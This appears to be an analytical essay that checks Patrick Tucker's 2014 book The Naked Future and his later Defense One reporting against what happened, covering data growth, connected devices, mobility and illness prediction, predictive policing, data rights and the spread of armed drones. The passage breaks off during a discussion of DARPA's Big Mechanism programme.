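# Patrick Tucker's The Naked Future (2014) and Defense One reporting, judged as forecasts

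## Tucker's forecasts and how to score them

Patrick Tucker is an American journalist and the science and technology editor of Defense One, a news site that covers the US military. Before that, according to his author page at Nextgov, a sister site, he spent nine years as deputy editor of *The Futurist*, the magazine of the World Future Society. In March 2014 he published *The Naked Future*, about what becomes predictable once phones, payment cards and sensors record most of what people do. Its subjects include illness, the weather, schooling, dating and crime. His reporting since then contains more forecasts, about drones, the prediction of conflict and the Pentagon's use of AI. Some of these are his own, but many come from the officials and engineers he interviewed. Enough of the forecasts can now be checked to judge how good they were.

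### What the book claims

The book makes two claims, and one could prove true without the other. The first is that much more of life will become predictable. Tucker bases this on telemetry, which means measuring something in one place and sending the data to another. On The Kojo Nnamdi Show, a Washington radio programme, in July 2014, he gave the example of a hospital patient whose heart monitor sends readings to a nurse's station down the hall. In what he calls the telemetric age, the same thing happens to healthy people all day, at home and at work. He said film studios used to question people as they left the theatre, whereas Netflix records where each viewer stops, skips and binges while they are watching. Kirkus Reviews (2014) quotes the book as predicting that "in the next two decades" people will be able to predict "huge areas of the future" far more accurately than ever before. Counted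 from publication, that period ends in 2034.

Tucker's second claim was that the power to predict would pass from institutions to individuals. In the introduction to the paperback of *The Naked Future*, Tucker (2015) calls a reader's data "nothing less than a superpower waiting to be harnessed". He argued the point at more length in a talk at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs in New York on 4 June 2014. In the transcript, Tucker and Myers' *The Naked Future*, he draws on the history of computing. Computers began as expensive military and academic machines, then businesses bought them, and finally consumers did. He expected data analysis to follow the same path. He also warned that being able to predict your own movements gives you a superpower, but if only someone else can predict them, you live in a surveillance state.

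Thong Nguyen of the International Peace Institute asked from the floor why individuals would overtake governments and corporations, which have more money and larger data sets. Tucker gave two answers. The first was that the big money lies in selling to consumers, so start-ups would emerge to sell people their own data in useful form. He called this "somewhat of an article of faith". The second was that institutions cannot use data without exposing it, and he cited Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency and the data theft at the retailer Target. The second answer is weaker, because a customer whose card number leaks gains no ability to predict anything.

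Tucker attached conditions to his optimism. He wanted laws against discrimination based on shared data, and he told the Carnegie audience that his hope assumed a democracy with accountable government and room for start-ups. Reason's *Welcome to the Naked Future* (2014), a friendly review, noted that he calls for more transparency from the police and other agencies without really exploring how to get it. A forecast that depends on new laws counts as a failure if nobody passes them, even if the technology arrives on time.

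### From quotation to verdict

The book's main sentence is hard to score as worded, because it's unclear how many areas count as "huge areas". Scoring its parts is easier, but it takes four steps, and the order matters.

The scorer first finds the forecast's exact words, in Tucker's own text or a transcript, and then decides whose forecast it is. It is an "own forecast" if Tucker makes the claim in his own voice and a "reported forecast" if he attributes it to an official or expert. If he repeats someone else's number and vouches for it, it counts as both. The scorer then sets the test, meaning the observable outcome and the date, before looking up what happened, because anyone who looks first will be tempted to pick the reading that gives the verdict they already favour. Finally, the scorer gives one of five verdicts: came true, partly true, failed, not yet due, or too vague to judge.

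Most mistakes happen at the first step, because other people's versions of a forecast are easier to find than the forecast itself. For example, a headline can change the claim. In 2014 Defense One ran an article by Tucker under a headline saying that every country would have armed drones within ten years. In the opening sentence, which the blog Afflictor reproduces, Tucker wrote that virtually every country "will be able to build or acquire" them, which could be true even if many countries had none.

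Penguin Random House also exaggerates when it advertises the book as showing how scientists can "anticipate the weather a year from now". Tucker was more careful on the radio. He described the Climate Corporation, a crop insurance firm that Monsanto had recently bought, and said its models predicted "not exactly the weather, per se" but the money a given farmer would lose to it, on plots of about two acres, two years out. He distinguished this from knowing when a particular storm would strike. An insurer can estimate average losses well without forecasting a single storm, so the two claims need different evidence. The blurb has some basis in the book, which has a chapter called "Fixing the weather", but the wording is the publisher's.

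The third trap is treating a reviewer's paraphrase as Tucker's own forecast. Nguyen, who had questioned Tucker at the Carnegie Council, writes in his Global Observatory review, *New Book Looks Beyond Big Data Into a Naked Future*, that by 2020 police will catch actual and potential criminals with video from satellites, drones and street cameras. The sentence has no quotation marks, although Nguyen uses them when he quotes Tucker elsewhere in the review. He may have condensed a passage of the book or extrapolated from it, so we can't score the forecast as Tucker's without his original wording.

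Reviews of *The Naked Future* also get numbers wrong. The Publishers Weekly review puts the data each person creates at 1.8 megabytes a year, but Tucker's figure in both talks is 1.8 million megabytes. The Spirituality & Practice review gives the growth in the world's data as 44-fold, from 8 zettabytes to 35. (A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.) That is only about a fourfold increase, and the starting figure should have been 0.8.

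The forecasts scored here are a hand-picked few from a much larger output; a single page of Tucker's archive at Nextgov lists twenty articles. Dated, quotable claims are the most likely to attract attention. Careful wording does not correct for this selection, so the share that came true is not an estimate of how often Tucker is right.

### Three numbers from June 2014

The Carnegie talk is a good place to start, because it contains three numerical forecasts with dates.

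Tucker told the audience that there would be 44 times as much digital information in 2020 as in 2009. IDC, a market research firm, produced the figure in a study paid for by EMC, a data-storage company. EMC's *Study Projects Nearly 45 Fold Annual Data Growth by 2020* (2010) put the data created in 2009 at 0.8 zettabytes and forecast growth by a factor of 44. A questioner, Don Simmons, doubted the forecast because storage and electricity cost money and the value of data might not keep growing. Tucker replied that the estimate was "probably conservative" and offered to buy everybody a drink in 2020 if he was wrong, so it counts as his own forecast. Simmons was asking whether growth would fall short, so the forecast comes true if the factor is 44 or more.

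IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* later put the data created or replicated in 2020 at 64.2 zettabytes. Dividing that by 0.8 gives about 80, so the forecast came true by a wide margin.

It was also out of date when he made it. EMC's *New Digital Universe Study Reveals Big Data Gap* (2012) had already raised the 2020 forecast to 40 zettabytes, and two months before the talk EMC's *Digital Universe Invaded By Sensors* (2014) raised it to 44 zettabytes, 55 times the 2009 amount. Tucker was right, though, to call his number conservative.

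The result supports the book less than the factor of 80 suggests. IDC supplied the forecast, the baseline and the final count, and revised its model along the way, so nobody independent measured the growth. Tucker named the health monitoring of ageing baby boomers as the biggest driver of growth, but IDC attributed the unusual jump in 2020 to people working, studying and entertaining themselves at home during the pandemic. IDC also estimated that less than 2 per cent of the new data survived into 2021. Tucker had conceded in 2014 that most data vanishes, but argued that analysts could still learn from it as it passed. He may be right, but a count of zettabytes cannot show whether he is, because a streamed film takes up far more bytes than a year of someone's heart rate data and analysts can learn much less about the person from it.

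The second number, 50 billion connected devices by 2020, is a reported forecast, since Tucker attributed it to Cisco, the maker of network equipment. It comes from *The Internet of Things* (2011), a white paper by Dave Evans, Cisco's chief futurist. Evans used an estimate of 500 million connected devices in 2003 and a finding by researchers in China that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years. At that rate, 500 million devices in 2003 would become about 1.2 billion in 2010, but the paper gives 12.5 billion. The same doubling rate takes 12.5 billion devices in 2010 to about 46 billion in 2020, close to the 50 billion forecast, so the forecast depends on a 2010 count that the paper's stated method could not produce.

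The actual figure was less than half the forecast. IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) counted 21.7 billion active devices at the end of that year, including phones and computers. Cisco's own later report (2020) gave 18.4 billion devices for 2018 and growth of 10 per cent a year, which implies about 22 billion in 2020. Definitions vary a good deal, and firms often cannot tell whether a device they counted as sold ever went online, but no count of this kind comes near 50 billion, so the forecast failed.

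Tucker had a lower estimate available here too, since the EMC release of April 2014 included IDC's forecast of 32 billion connected devices by 2020. He used IDC's forecast for data but Cisco's for devices, where IDC's was closer. By 2016 Evans himself had lowered his estimate to 30 billion, and he told IEEE Spectrum that people "latch onto numbers that seem really hard to fathom" (*Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020*, 2016). Excluding phones and computers, the total is still well short of 50 billion. IoT Analytics' *State of enterprise IoT* (2026) gives 21.1 billion such devices for the end of 2025, and IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports that the same firm expects more than 50 billion by 2035.

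Salesmanship doesn't explain both misses. Cisco sells the equipment that connects devices, and its forecast was too high, but EMC sold storage, and the forecast it paid for was too low. The world made nearly twice the data Tucker expected with fewer than half the devices, which is rather odd for a theory of the telemetric age.

**Cars.** The third number is Tucker's own and the boldest. He said, "We are going to have 10 times fewer cars in the next 20 years." Driverless cars would use people's data to predict when someone was about to leave. They would turn up without being called and park far away afterwards, so a city would need far fewer of them.

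The forecast is ambiguous because "we" might mean New York, which Tucker had just been discussing, or the United States. If it means the United States, a tenfold cut would leave the country with no more than a tenth of its 2014 vehicles by June 2034. Federal Highway Administration figures show that registered vehicles rose from about 260 million in 2014 to about 283 million in 2022. To fall to 26 million in time, the fleet would have to shrink by more than a quarter every year from now on.

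The idea behind it has some merit, since a private car is parked for most of the day. But people want to travel at the same times, and a shared fleet has to be large enough for rush hour.

Tucker also said that self-driving cars would be on the streets of Manhattan "before too long", and that engineers had already done the hard part, getting a machine to understand the terrain ahead. "Before too long" is too vague to judge. The remark about the hard part has held up badly. Waymo, Google's sister company, carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but New York City didn't issue its first permit for testing autonomous cars until August 2025. That permit went to Waymo and required a trained specialist at the wheel.

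### One probability

Verdicts of this kind do not reflect how sure the forecaster was. When a forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

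Under this rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If a forecaster states probability *p* and the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is due to luck, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

Tucker put an explicit probability on a public event once in the Carnegie talk. Three weeks earlier, the European Union's highest court had ruled that people could ask Google to remove certain links from search results for their name. When an audience member asked about this "right to be forgotten", Tucker gave it "a 50-50" chance of being implemented as then envisioned.

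The right has lasted. The EU included a right to erasure in its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, and Google has removed well over a million links from the results it shows in Europe. In 2019 the same court held that Google need not remove them worldwide, and the pages themselves usually stay online. The right has therefore worked as envisioned if the aim was to let Europeans get links removed, but not if it was to make the information disappear everywhere.

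A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are both 0.25. We can't infer skill from that score, since someone who knew nothing about European law could get it by guessing 50-50, and so could an expert who had studied the case and found it evenly balanced.

His unhedged statements would have told us more. Suppose that "we are going to have" means a probability of 1. The data forecast then scores a perfect 0, and the car forecast will score 1 if it fails in 2034. The average would then be 0.5, twice as bad as answering 50-50 to both. Tucker also said, without giving a probability, that even a successful right to be forgotten would be temporary, because technology would soon leave any such law "toothless". He set no date, so that forecast can't be scored either. A 90 per cent forecast that the right would lapse within ten years would have scored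 0.81.

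## The book's forecasts on movement, illness, crime and personal data

### Movement

In the Carnegie talk, Tucker asked who in the room was at least 80 per cent certain where they would be in a year and a half. Nobody raised a hand. He then told them that a phone could predict this. In the transcript (Tucker and Myers), he describes how John Krumm of Microsoft paid people to carry GPS receivers and, after "3,200 days" of recordings, could predict a subject's location 80 weeks ahead with more than 80 per cent accuracy. A guess based only on the subject's home and workplace would be right about half the time.

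The experiment comes from Sadilek and Krumm's *Far Out* (2012). They had 32,268 days of recordings, so Tucker seems to have dropped a digit. That total covers 703 subjects, 396 of them vehicles such as shuttles and vans, with an average of 46 days each. Tucker said on The Kojo Nnamdi Show that the researchers followed the receivers for six years, but the longest unbroken record in the paper is 1,247 days, or less than three and a half years.

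Sadilek and Krumm first turned each day into a row of numbers. In one version, they divided the globe into triangles with 400-metre sides, picked the ten that a subject visited most, and grouped the rest of the world as "other". For each hour, the row holds the probability that the subject is in each of these eleven places. Eight more numbers record the day of the week and whether it is a public holiday, making 272 in all.

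They then looked for patterns that recur across a subject's days, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. They called the patterns "eigendays". One subject's second eigenday, for instance, linked weekends, holidays and Tuesdays with evenings at home. Leaving aside some rescaling, any day *d* is roughly the subject's average day plus a weighted mix of eigendays:

*d* ≈ μ + *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*E*ₙ

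Ten eigendays were enough to reconstruct nearly every subject's log with over 90 per cent accuracy. To predict where someone will be on a future date, the program finds the combination of eigendays that best fits the date's weekday and any holiday, then uses it to calculate a location for each hour. Counting recent days more heavily cut the error by about 27 per cent.

Sadilek and Krumm trained the model on the first half of each subject's record and tested it on the second. It was right 84 per cent of the time for people carrying GPS loggers, which is presumably where Tucker's "higher than 80 percent" comes from. But half of a 46-day record is 23 days, so the typical test looked a few weeks ahead. The 80-week result comes from a single subject with 162 weeks of data. Sadilek and Krumm call the accuracy at 80 weeks high, but they give the error in kilometres, not a percentage. The 50 per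 cent baseline does not appear in the paper. The main baseline predicted the subject's usual place at that hour on that type of day, and they describe it as "quite powerful".

The two researchers told The Art of Doing that a model like this predicts a typical Tuesday and, if someone moves to another city, adapts afterwards. Wednesdays were the easiest to predict and weekends the hardest. Tucker knew that people rarely need a phone to tell them where they will be on a Wednesday. In the book's introduction, a phone notifies its owner that it is Monday and he is probably going to work. A better phone then alerts him that he will run into an old girlfriend who has just become engaged.

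Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues (2024), in *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility*, measured the gap between those two phones. They used GPS traces from Boston, Seattle and New York in early 2020 and counted a prediction as correct if the next place was among the model's top five guesses. A model built from a person's own history scored about 0.97 on trips that closely matched that person's earlier ones and 0.000 on trips that shared little with them. The zero is almost inevitable, because the model can only suggest moves the person has made before. A model built from everybody's movements scored between 0.40 and 0.47 on the same unusual trips.

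They then combined the two:

*M* = (1 − *S*) × *I* + *S* × *C*

*I* is the prediction from the person's own history and *C* is the prediction from the crowd's. *S* runs from 0, when the person always goes to the same place next, to 1, when their past doesn't help predict where they will go. The less regular someone is, the more the model relies on the crowd's history. In New York during the pandemic, the score of the model based on individual history alone fell from 0.48 in the spring to 0.29 by late summer, while the combined model's score fell only from 0.66 to 0.57.

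More data about one person will not make their movements fully predictable. The 2025 review *Predictability of Complex Systems* puts the theoretical limit on predicting movement at about 93 per cent and attributes it partly to people's habit of exploring new places. *One rule does not fit all* (Napoli, Karsai and Moro, 2026) adds that a model can be accurate for a population and still be systematically wrong about some individuals in it.

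The forecast that people's phones would predict their movements has partly come true. Phones now suggest when to leave for work, but they do not predict the chance meeting that Tucker used to promote the idea. Data about strangers helps most in predicting unusual trips, and an individual does not have that data.

### Illness

Tucker's example for illness was a study of 4 million tweets from about 6,000 New Yorkers. He said it could predict 18 per cent of the flu transmissions between them. On the radio he described a school nurse who sends a boy home because data about his friends show that he is about to fall ill.

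For *Predicting Disease Transmission from Geo-Tagged Micro-Blog Data*, Sadilek, Kautz and Silenzio collected tweets from the New York area for one month from 18 May 2010. They concentrated on 6,237 people who had each posted more than 100 tweets with a GPS location, and who together posted 2.5 million of them. Tucker's figure of 4 million is closer to the 4.4 million total for everyone in the sample.

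Sadilek and colleagues first trained a program to distinguish real illness from phrases such as "sick of" and "Bieber fever", and it found 2,047 tweets that mentioned symptoms. They counted a person as ill for up to four days after such a tweet, and two people as having met if both visited the same 100-metre square within 12 hours. A second model used 25 values to estimate whether a person was ill on a given day. These were the weekday and three counts for that day and each of the seven before it: encounters with sick people, different sick people met, and sick Twitter friends.

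At the model's best, 94 per cent of the days it marked as ill were ill days by the study's definition (its precision), but it found only 18 per cent of all such days (its recall). Tucker presented this recall figure as a share of transmissions. Nobody in the study observed a transmission, and no doctor confirmed an illness. The tweets might have described flu, a cold or something else with similar symptoms, and late May is outside New York's usual flu season.

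Tucker left out the more impressive figure, that the warnings were right 94 times in 100. Such warnings would be useful even if they missed most illnesses, but "right" here means that they agreed with what people tweeted about themselves. Sadilek and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.73 between their illness counts and an outside measure, Google Flu Trends, but that measure estimated flu levels from web searches.

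In the month Tucker's book came out, David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* that Google Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 it had predicted more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. This is evidence against inferring illness from online behaviour, though Google was estimating totals for whole regions, not warning individuals.

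Tucker also expected accuracy to rise as everybody began adding locations to their tweets. This didn't happen, and in 2019 Twitter removed the option to attach a precise location, saying that most people never used it.

Medical records gave better results. In September 2025 Artem Shmatko and colleagues described in *Nature* a model called Delphi-2M, which estimates a person's future risk of more than 1,000 diseases. They trained it on the histories of about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study. Its average AUC was about 0.76, meaning that, given one person who goes on to develop a disease and one who does not, it assigns the first a higher risk about 76 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. On 1.9 million Danish records the average fell to about 0.67. Delphi-2M can rank people by their risk over years, but a school nurse could not use it to predict that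 a particular boy will be ill tomorrow.

Watches come closer for infections. Arash Alavi and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2021 that an alert system based on heart rate and steps had flagged 67 of 84 people with Covid-19, either before they had symptoms or without their ever having any. During the pandemic, Apple and Google also built a version of Tucker's contact warning, which let phones record which other phones had been nearby and warn their owners if someone they had been near later tested positive. The designers made sure that the phone could not reveal who the infected person was, whereas Tucker had promised that we would be able to identify "the person that is about to give you the flu". A study of the app for England and Wales, which health officials closed in 2023, found that about 6 per cent of the people it warned later tested positive.

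The book's forecast of personal illness warnings has partly come true. Millions of people received them for one disease during an emergency, and today's watches can flag unusual readings, but people still don't get routine warnings that they will have a cold tomorrow.

### Crime

In the Carnegie talk, Tucker made three claims about crime. He said that police across the country already used forecasting, and that ordinary people would also be able to consult crime forecasts. He predicted that in "the very near future" people could see their own changing risk of becoming a victim, calculated from who they were, what they were doing and where. He also said China was a very good example of where a "nightmare scenario" might occur.

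The best-known product for forecasting where crime would happen was PredPol, which marked 500-by-500-foot squares for officers to patrol. In 2023 reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, checked 23,631 of PredPol's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. They left out places the police had patrolled, since a patrol could have scared an offender away. Fewer than 100 of the predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a hit rate of under 0.5%.

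That figure needs a baseline, because serious crime is rare on any one block during any one shift and squares chosen at random would also score close to zero. In trials in Los Angeles and Kent, George Mohler, a co-founder of PredPol, and colleagues found that the algorithm anticipated between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. Both results can be correct, since the software may choose places better than an analyst and still send officers to hundreds of squares where nothing happens.

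Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing its cost. It had ended LASER, a programme that scored individuals, a year earlier, after the police department's inspector general found inconsistencies in how officers chose and tracked people. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which sells a similar patrol tool, took over parts of the business.

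Chicago's "heat list" scored residents on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. RAND, a research organisation, studied the 426 people on the 2013 version and found that they were no more likely to be shot than a comparison group, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list grew anyway, and Upturn, a group that works on technology and civil rights, found almost 400,000 people on it, of whom almost 290,000 had scores high enough to bring extra police scrutiny. Age was the most important factor in the score. Upturn objects more broadly that public discussion of predictive policing concentrates on the forecasts and neglects the historical police data behind them. If those data reflect where officers used to look, officers who follow the forecasts will return to the same places. Chicago dropped the list in 2019.

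Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and the ban does not generally cover forecasts about places. Britain is outside the EU, and Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used predictive policing. Most of these forces had made forecasts about places, and eleven had made them about individuals.

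The forecast that police prediction would spread is partly true. Many more forces adopted the method, but two of the American cities that had made it famous abandoned it. The forecast that citizens would have the same power failed. People can look at maps of past crimes, and apps such as Citizen alert them to emergencies nearby, but neither calculates a person's own risk from moment to moment. The phrase "the very near future" is vague, but it cannot reasonably cover twelve years.

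Tucker's warning that someone would eventually be "preemptively arrested", in China or somewhere similar, came true in Xinjiang. The police there run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. According to a Chinese government document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and criminally detained 706. Human Rights Watch found that the system treated lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity, as suspicious. Tucker deserves some credit, though a questioner had raised China first and it was a fairly obvious candidate. He also told the questioner that China was in many ways getting better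 than it had been in the 1990s and that there was "something inevitable about that too", which was badly wrong for Xinjiang.

In a review for The Global Observatory at the time, Thong Nguyen called Tucker's central claim "not airtight" and asked what the old regimes of Egypt, Tunisia and Libya would have done with a method for predicting the Arab Spring.

### Control of personal data

In the talk, Tucker answered such worries by saying that ordinary people would get the same tools, despite the larger data sets that Nguyen had pointed to. The book's introduction is more cautious, and says that the balance of power will shift "somewhat" towards individuals. Other reviewers doubted even that. getAbstract's *Summary of The Naked Future* called Tucker "too rosy at times". Reason's reviewer thought the main issue was how transparent the government itself would be, and preferred the remedy of the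 writer David Brin, who wanted citizens to be able to watch the police through the same cameras used to watch the public.

Tucker was right about people's access to their own data. He praised the European law that obliged Facebook to hand over users' data on request and wanted Americans to have the same right. The EU strengthened that right in 2018, and since September 2025 its Data Act has also let people obtain the data their connected devices produce. California gave its residents a right of access in 2020, and about twenty states now have general privacy laws, although Congress has not passed a national one. American patients can also download their medical records to a phone, as Tucker hoped when he praised the start-up Prime.

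Tictrac, Tucker's favourite example of a consumer data company, has a less encouraging history. It let people combine their email, exercise and social media records and look for connections, such as whether messages from a particular person coincided with heavier drinking. Tucker predicted that once such services took off, they would make the business market look "small and squalid". Tictrac instead sold wellness programmes to employers and insurers. Dialogue, a Canadian health company, bought it in 2022, and the insurer Sun Life bought Dialogue the following year.

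AI chatbots have revived the consumer version. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. This is the closest yet to the service Tucker described. Users can now have a blood test or a trend in their sleep explained without hiring an analyst. But their data go to a large company, and they get no access to other people's data.

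That matters because these predictions about one person depend on data about others. Bontorin's model used the crowd's movements, the Twitter model used posts from sick strangers, and Delphi-2M used 400,000 medical histories. Tucker tells readers that their data are theirs first because they created them, but a right to one's own data does not provide the other people's records that a prediction requires. Withholding one's own data also gives only limited protection. Reason describes another of Sadilek's studies, in which the locations two friends shared on Twitter were enough to place a person who shared none to within about 100 metres 47 per cent of the time.

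Governments have also been combining their records. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records. The next month the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration officials the addresses of people they were seeking, though courts later restricted the arrangement. Tucker expected the tension between "empowered individuals and declining institutions" to be the main theme of two decades, so his forecast of a shift in power is not yet due. After twelve years, institutions have gained more predictive power than individuals have, although individuals have gained access to their data.

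In August 2025 Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, DC, and took control of the city's police. Tucker wrote an article about it headlined "How Trump's DC takeover could supercharge surveillance". The summary on his Nextgov page makes the firmer claim that the declaration, with new technology, "will give government broad new abilities to watch and monitor citizens". Editors often write headlines and summaries, so the difference between "could" and "will" may not be his. The emergency powers over the police lapsed after 30 days. The forecast is too vague to judge without a measure of what counts as a broad new ability.

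Tucker made a more specific forecast about health data in 2014. Eva Schweitzer, a member of the Carnegie audience, imagined a government that knew who had diabetes, saw them buying too much sugar and cut off their Medicare or Social Security. Tucker replied, "I do not see that happening in the United States." He thought Americans would react furiously to any attempt. No federal programme has done this so far. In 2025 the Agriculture Department began granting the nearest equivalent, waivers that let states stop people from buying soft drinks or sweets with food aid, but those rules apply to all recipients, whatever their health. A new work requirement for many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, takes effect nationally in January 2027. Serious illness exempts people from it, so medical data can help them keep their cover. Tucker's forecast has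 held for twelve years, but he gave no end date, so the verdict can only be "not yet due".

Tucker made no forecast in the talk about the use of health-programme data for immigration enforcement. In July 2025 the agency that runs Medicaid agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) access to the personal details of Medicaid's 79 million enrollees. Twenty states sued. A federal judge blocked the sharing of their residents' data in August, then ruled in December that ICE could receive addresses and other basic details but not medical records. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company, had built ICE a tool that maps possible deportation targets using addresses from Medicaid and other sources, and scores how likely each address is to be current.

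## Forecasts of 2014 to 2017 on drones, conflict prediction and networked forces

Tucker's forecasts for Defense One are easier to date than those in the book, because each appeared in a news story. In some stories, he and his sources disagree about how much to predict.

### Armed drones

The best-known forecast is Tucker's *Every Country Will Have Armed Drones Within 10 Years*, published in May 2014. In his opening sentence, Tucker makes a weaker claim than the headline, that countries "will be able to build or acquire" armed drones, by which he meant drones "capable of firing missiles". The deadline for both claims was May 2024. When he wrote, only a handful of countries had such drones, including the United States, Britain, Israel and China.

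The headline matches what Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told Tucker: "Within the next 10 years, every country will have these." Sam Brannen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies agreed with caveats. He thought every country could have access to something like the American Predator within five years, and to heavier aircraft like the Reaper in five to ten. Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor and former Navy fighter pilot, accepted that most countries could have armed drones in ten years but called it "premature to say that they will". She said a drone that carries missiles has to be large and needs an expensive ground station. Tucker's opening sentence is closer to Brannen's and Cummings's views than to his headline.

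Nearly six years later, the headline's forecast looked very unlikely to come true. Holland Michel (2020) wrote in *Unarmed and Dangerous*, a report from Bard College's drone research centre, that only 12 of the 95 countries with military drones were confirmed to operate armed ones. Another 22 were buying or developing armed drones, or had operated them in the past.

Then the numbers rose quickly. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, tracks the larger reusable type that the Reaper represents. It listed 26 countries in *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), though it was unsure whether four of them had working aircraft, and 48 in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). The November 2026 edition of *States operating armed MALE drones* has entries for 54 operators and eight countries that are close to joining them. (MALE stands for medium altitude, long endurance.)

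That edition also gives delivery dates, which allow a rough count at the deadline. Excluding countries that received their drones after May 2024, such as Kenya and Croatia, the total is 43 to 48, depending on whether it includes doubtful cases such as Somalia, where Turkish forces may have been flying the aircraft. No more than a quarter of the world's countries had them, so the headline and Sharkey's forecast were wrong. Tucker had named India and South Africa as countries that wanted armed drones, and neither is among the 54. India gave up on its own design in January 2024, and a diplomatic row has put its order for American drones, due in 2029, in doubt.

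Tucker's own claim is about ability, and the best evidence for it is the list of countries that have bought drones. Togo, Djibouti and the Maldives all have Turkey's Bayraktar TB2. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six, including weapons, maintenance and training. Turkey appears willing to sell "to almost anyone", according to Drone Wars UK.

Nobody in Tucker's article mentions Turkey. Sharkey expected Chinese exports to spread the technology, and China did sell many drones. But the Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) attributes 65 per cent of 69 armed-drone sales since 2018 to Turkey, 26 per cent to China and 8 per cent to the United States. Brannen's forecast held up well. He had warned that American reluctance to export would not stop the spread and would send buyers to other suppliers.

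A country may not get armed drones even when another is willing to sell them. Angola ordered Turkish drones in 2023 and was still waiting in late 2026, after reports that it was short of money. Serbia dropped a planned purchase because Turkey had supplied Kosovo. So Tucker's sentence is partly true for missile-firing drones.

All these counts leave out one-way attack drones, which carry a warhead and explode when they hit the target. In 2017 Bard College found about 35 types in eight countries. By 2023 a survey had found more than 210 types from 32 producer countries, according to Gettinger's *One way attack* (2023). Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* says Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million small piloted ones in 2025. This is a 900-fold increase, which the paper misstates as 900 per cent. It also says small drones now inflict about 80 per cent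 of battlefield casualties in Ukraine.

Non-state groups also use armed drones. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports that six such groups carried out a drone attack in 2018 and 91 did in 2023. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 over five years. If a drug cartel can arm a shop-bought quadcopter, almost any government can, so Tucker's sentence came true on this broader definition.

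The headline is still wrong. Molloy writes that 118 nations now have armed military drones, more than twice the Drone Wars UK figure, but she doesn't say how she arrived at her number. Even her count would leave out some 75 countries, and a few countries, such as Costa Rica, have no armed forces.

| Forecast for May 2024 | Larger reusable drones only | Small explosive drones included |
|---|---|---|
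| Every country will have them (headline, Sharkey) | Failed | Failed |
| Virtually every country will be able to build or acquire them (Tucker) | Partly true | Came true |

Tucker wrote of drones that fire missiles, so the narrower column is the fairer one to judge him by. The boundary between drones and missiles is getting harder to draw, however. Peter Singer of the Brookings Institution told him in 2014 that there was "a fuzzy line between cruise missiles and drones", and SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that technical advances are making one-way drones more like short-range missiles. The counts are also uncertain. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Uncrewed military systems* argues that unclassified sources no longer allow anyone to track who has bought what.

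In the article's second sentence, Tucker makes another forecast of his own, that armed drones would be used for targeted killings, terrorism and the suppression of civil unrest. The United States was already using them for targeted killings. Islamic State dropped grenades from quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. The evidence on unrest is thinner, but in 2018 Israeli forces used drones to drop tear gas on protesters at the Gaza border. The forecast came true if tear gas counts as a weapon.

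### Conflict prediction

In April 2015, Tucker's Defense One article *Can the Military Make a Prediction Machine?* described a more ambitious idea, a tool that would let leaders position soldiers, police and humanitarian relief "long before the action starts". He hedged the forecast with an "if" and a "perhaps", and made it conditional on the Pentagon first helping to create a machine that could identify cause and effect across thousands of signals.

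Correlation is often enough for a forecast that nobody intends to act on. If riots usually follow a jump in bread prices, an analyst can forecast riots by watching bread prices. But a commander who sends troops changes the situation, and past correlations may no longer hold. Paul Cohen, who ran the Big Mechanism programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), made the same point in DARPA's *Big Mechanism Seeks the "Whys" Hidden in Big Data* (2014), saying that predicting how a patient will respond to a drug, or an economy to a new tax, takes a causal model.

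Big Mechanism was meant to build such models automatically, starting with cancer. Computers would read research papers and extract fragments, such as one protein activating another. They would assemble the fragments into a network and use it to work out what changes might control the disease. Cohen chose cancer partly because biologists write about mechanisms explicitly. He expected computers to find causes and effects more easily in their papers than in "the literatures of sociology or economics", where most writing about the causes of war would belong.

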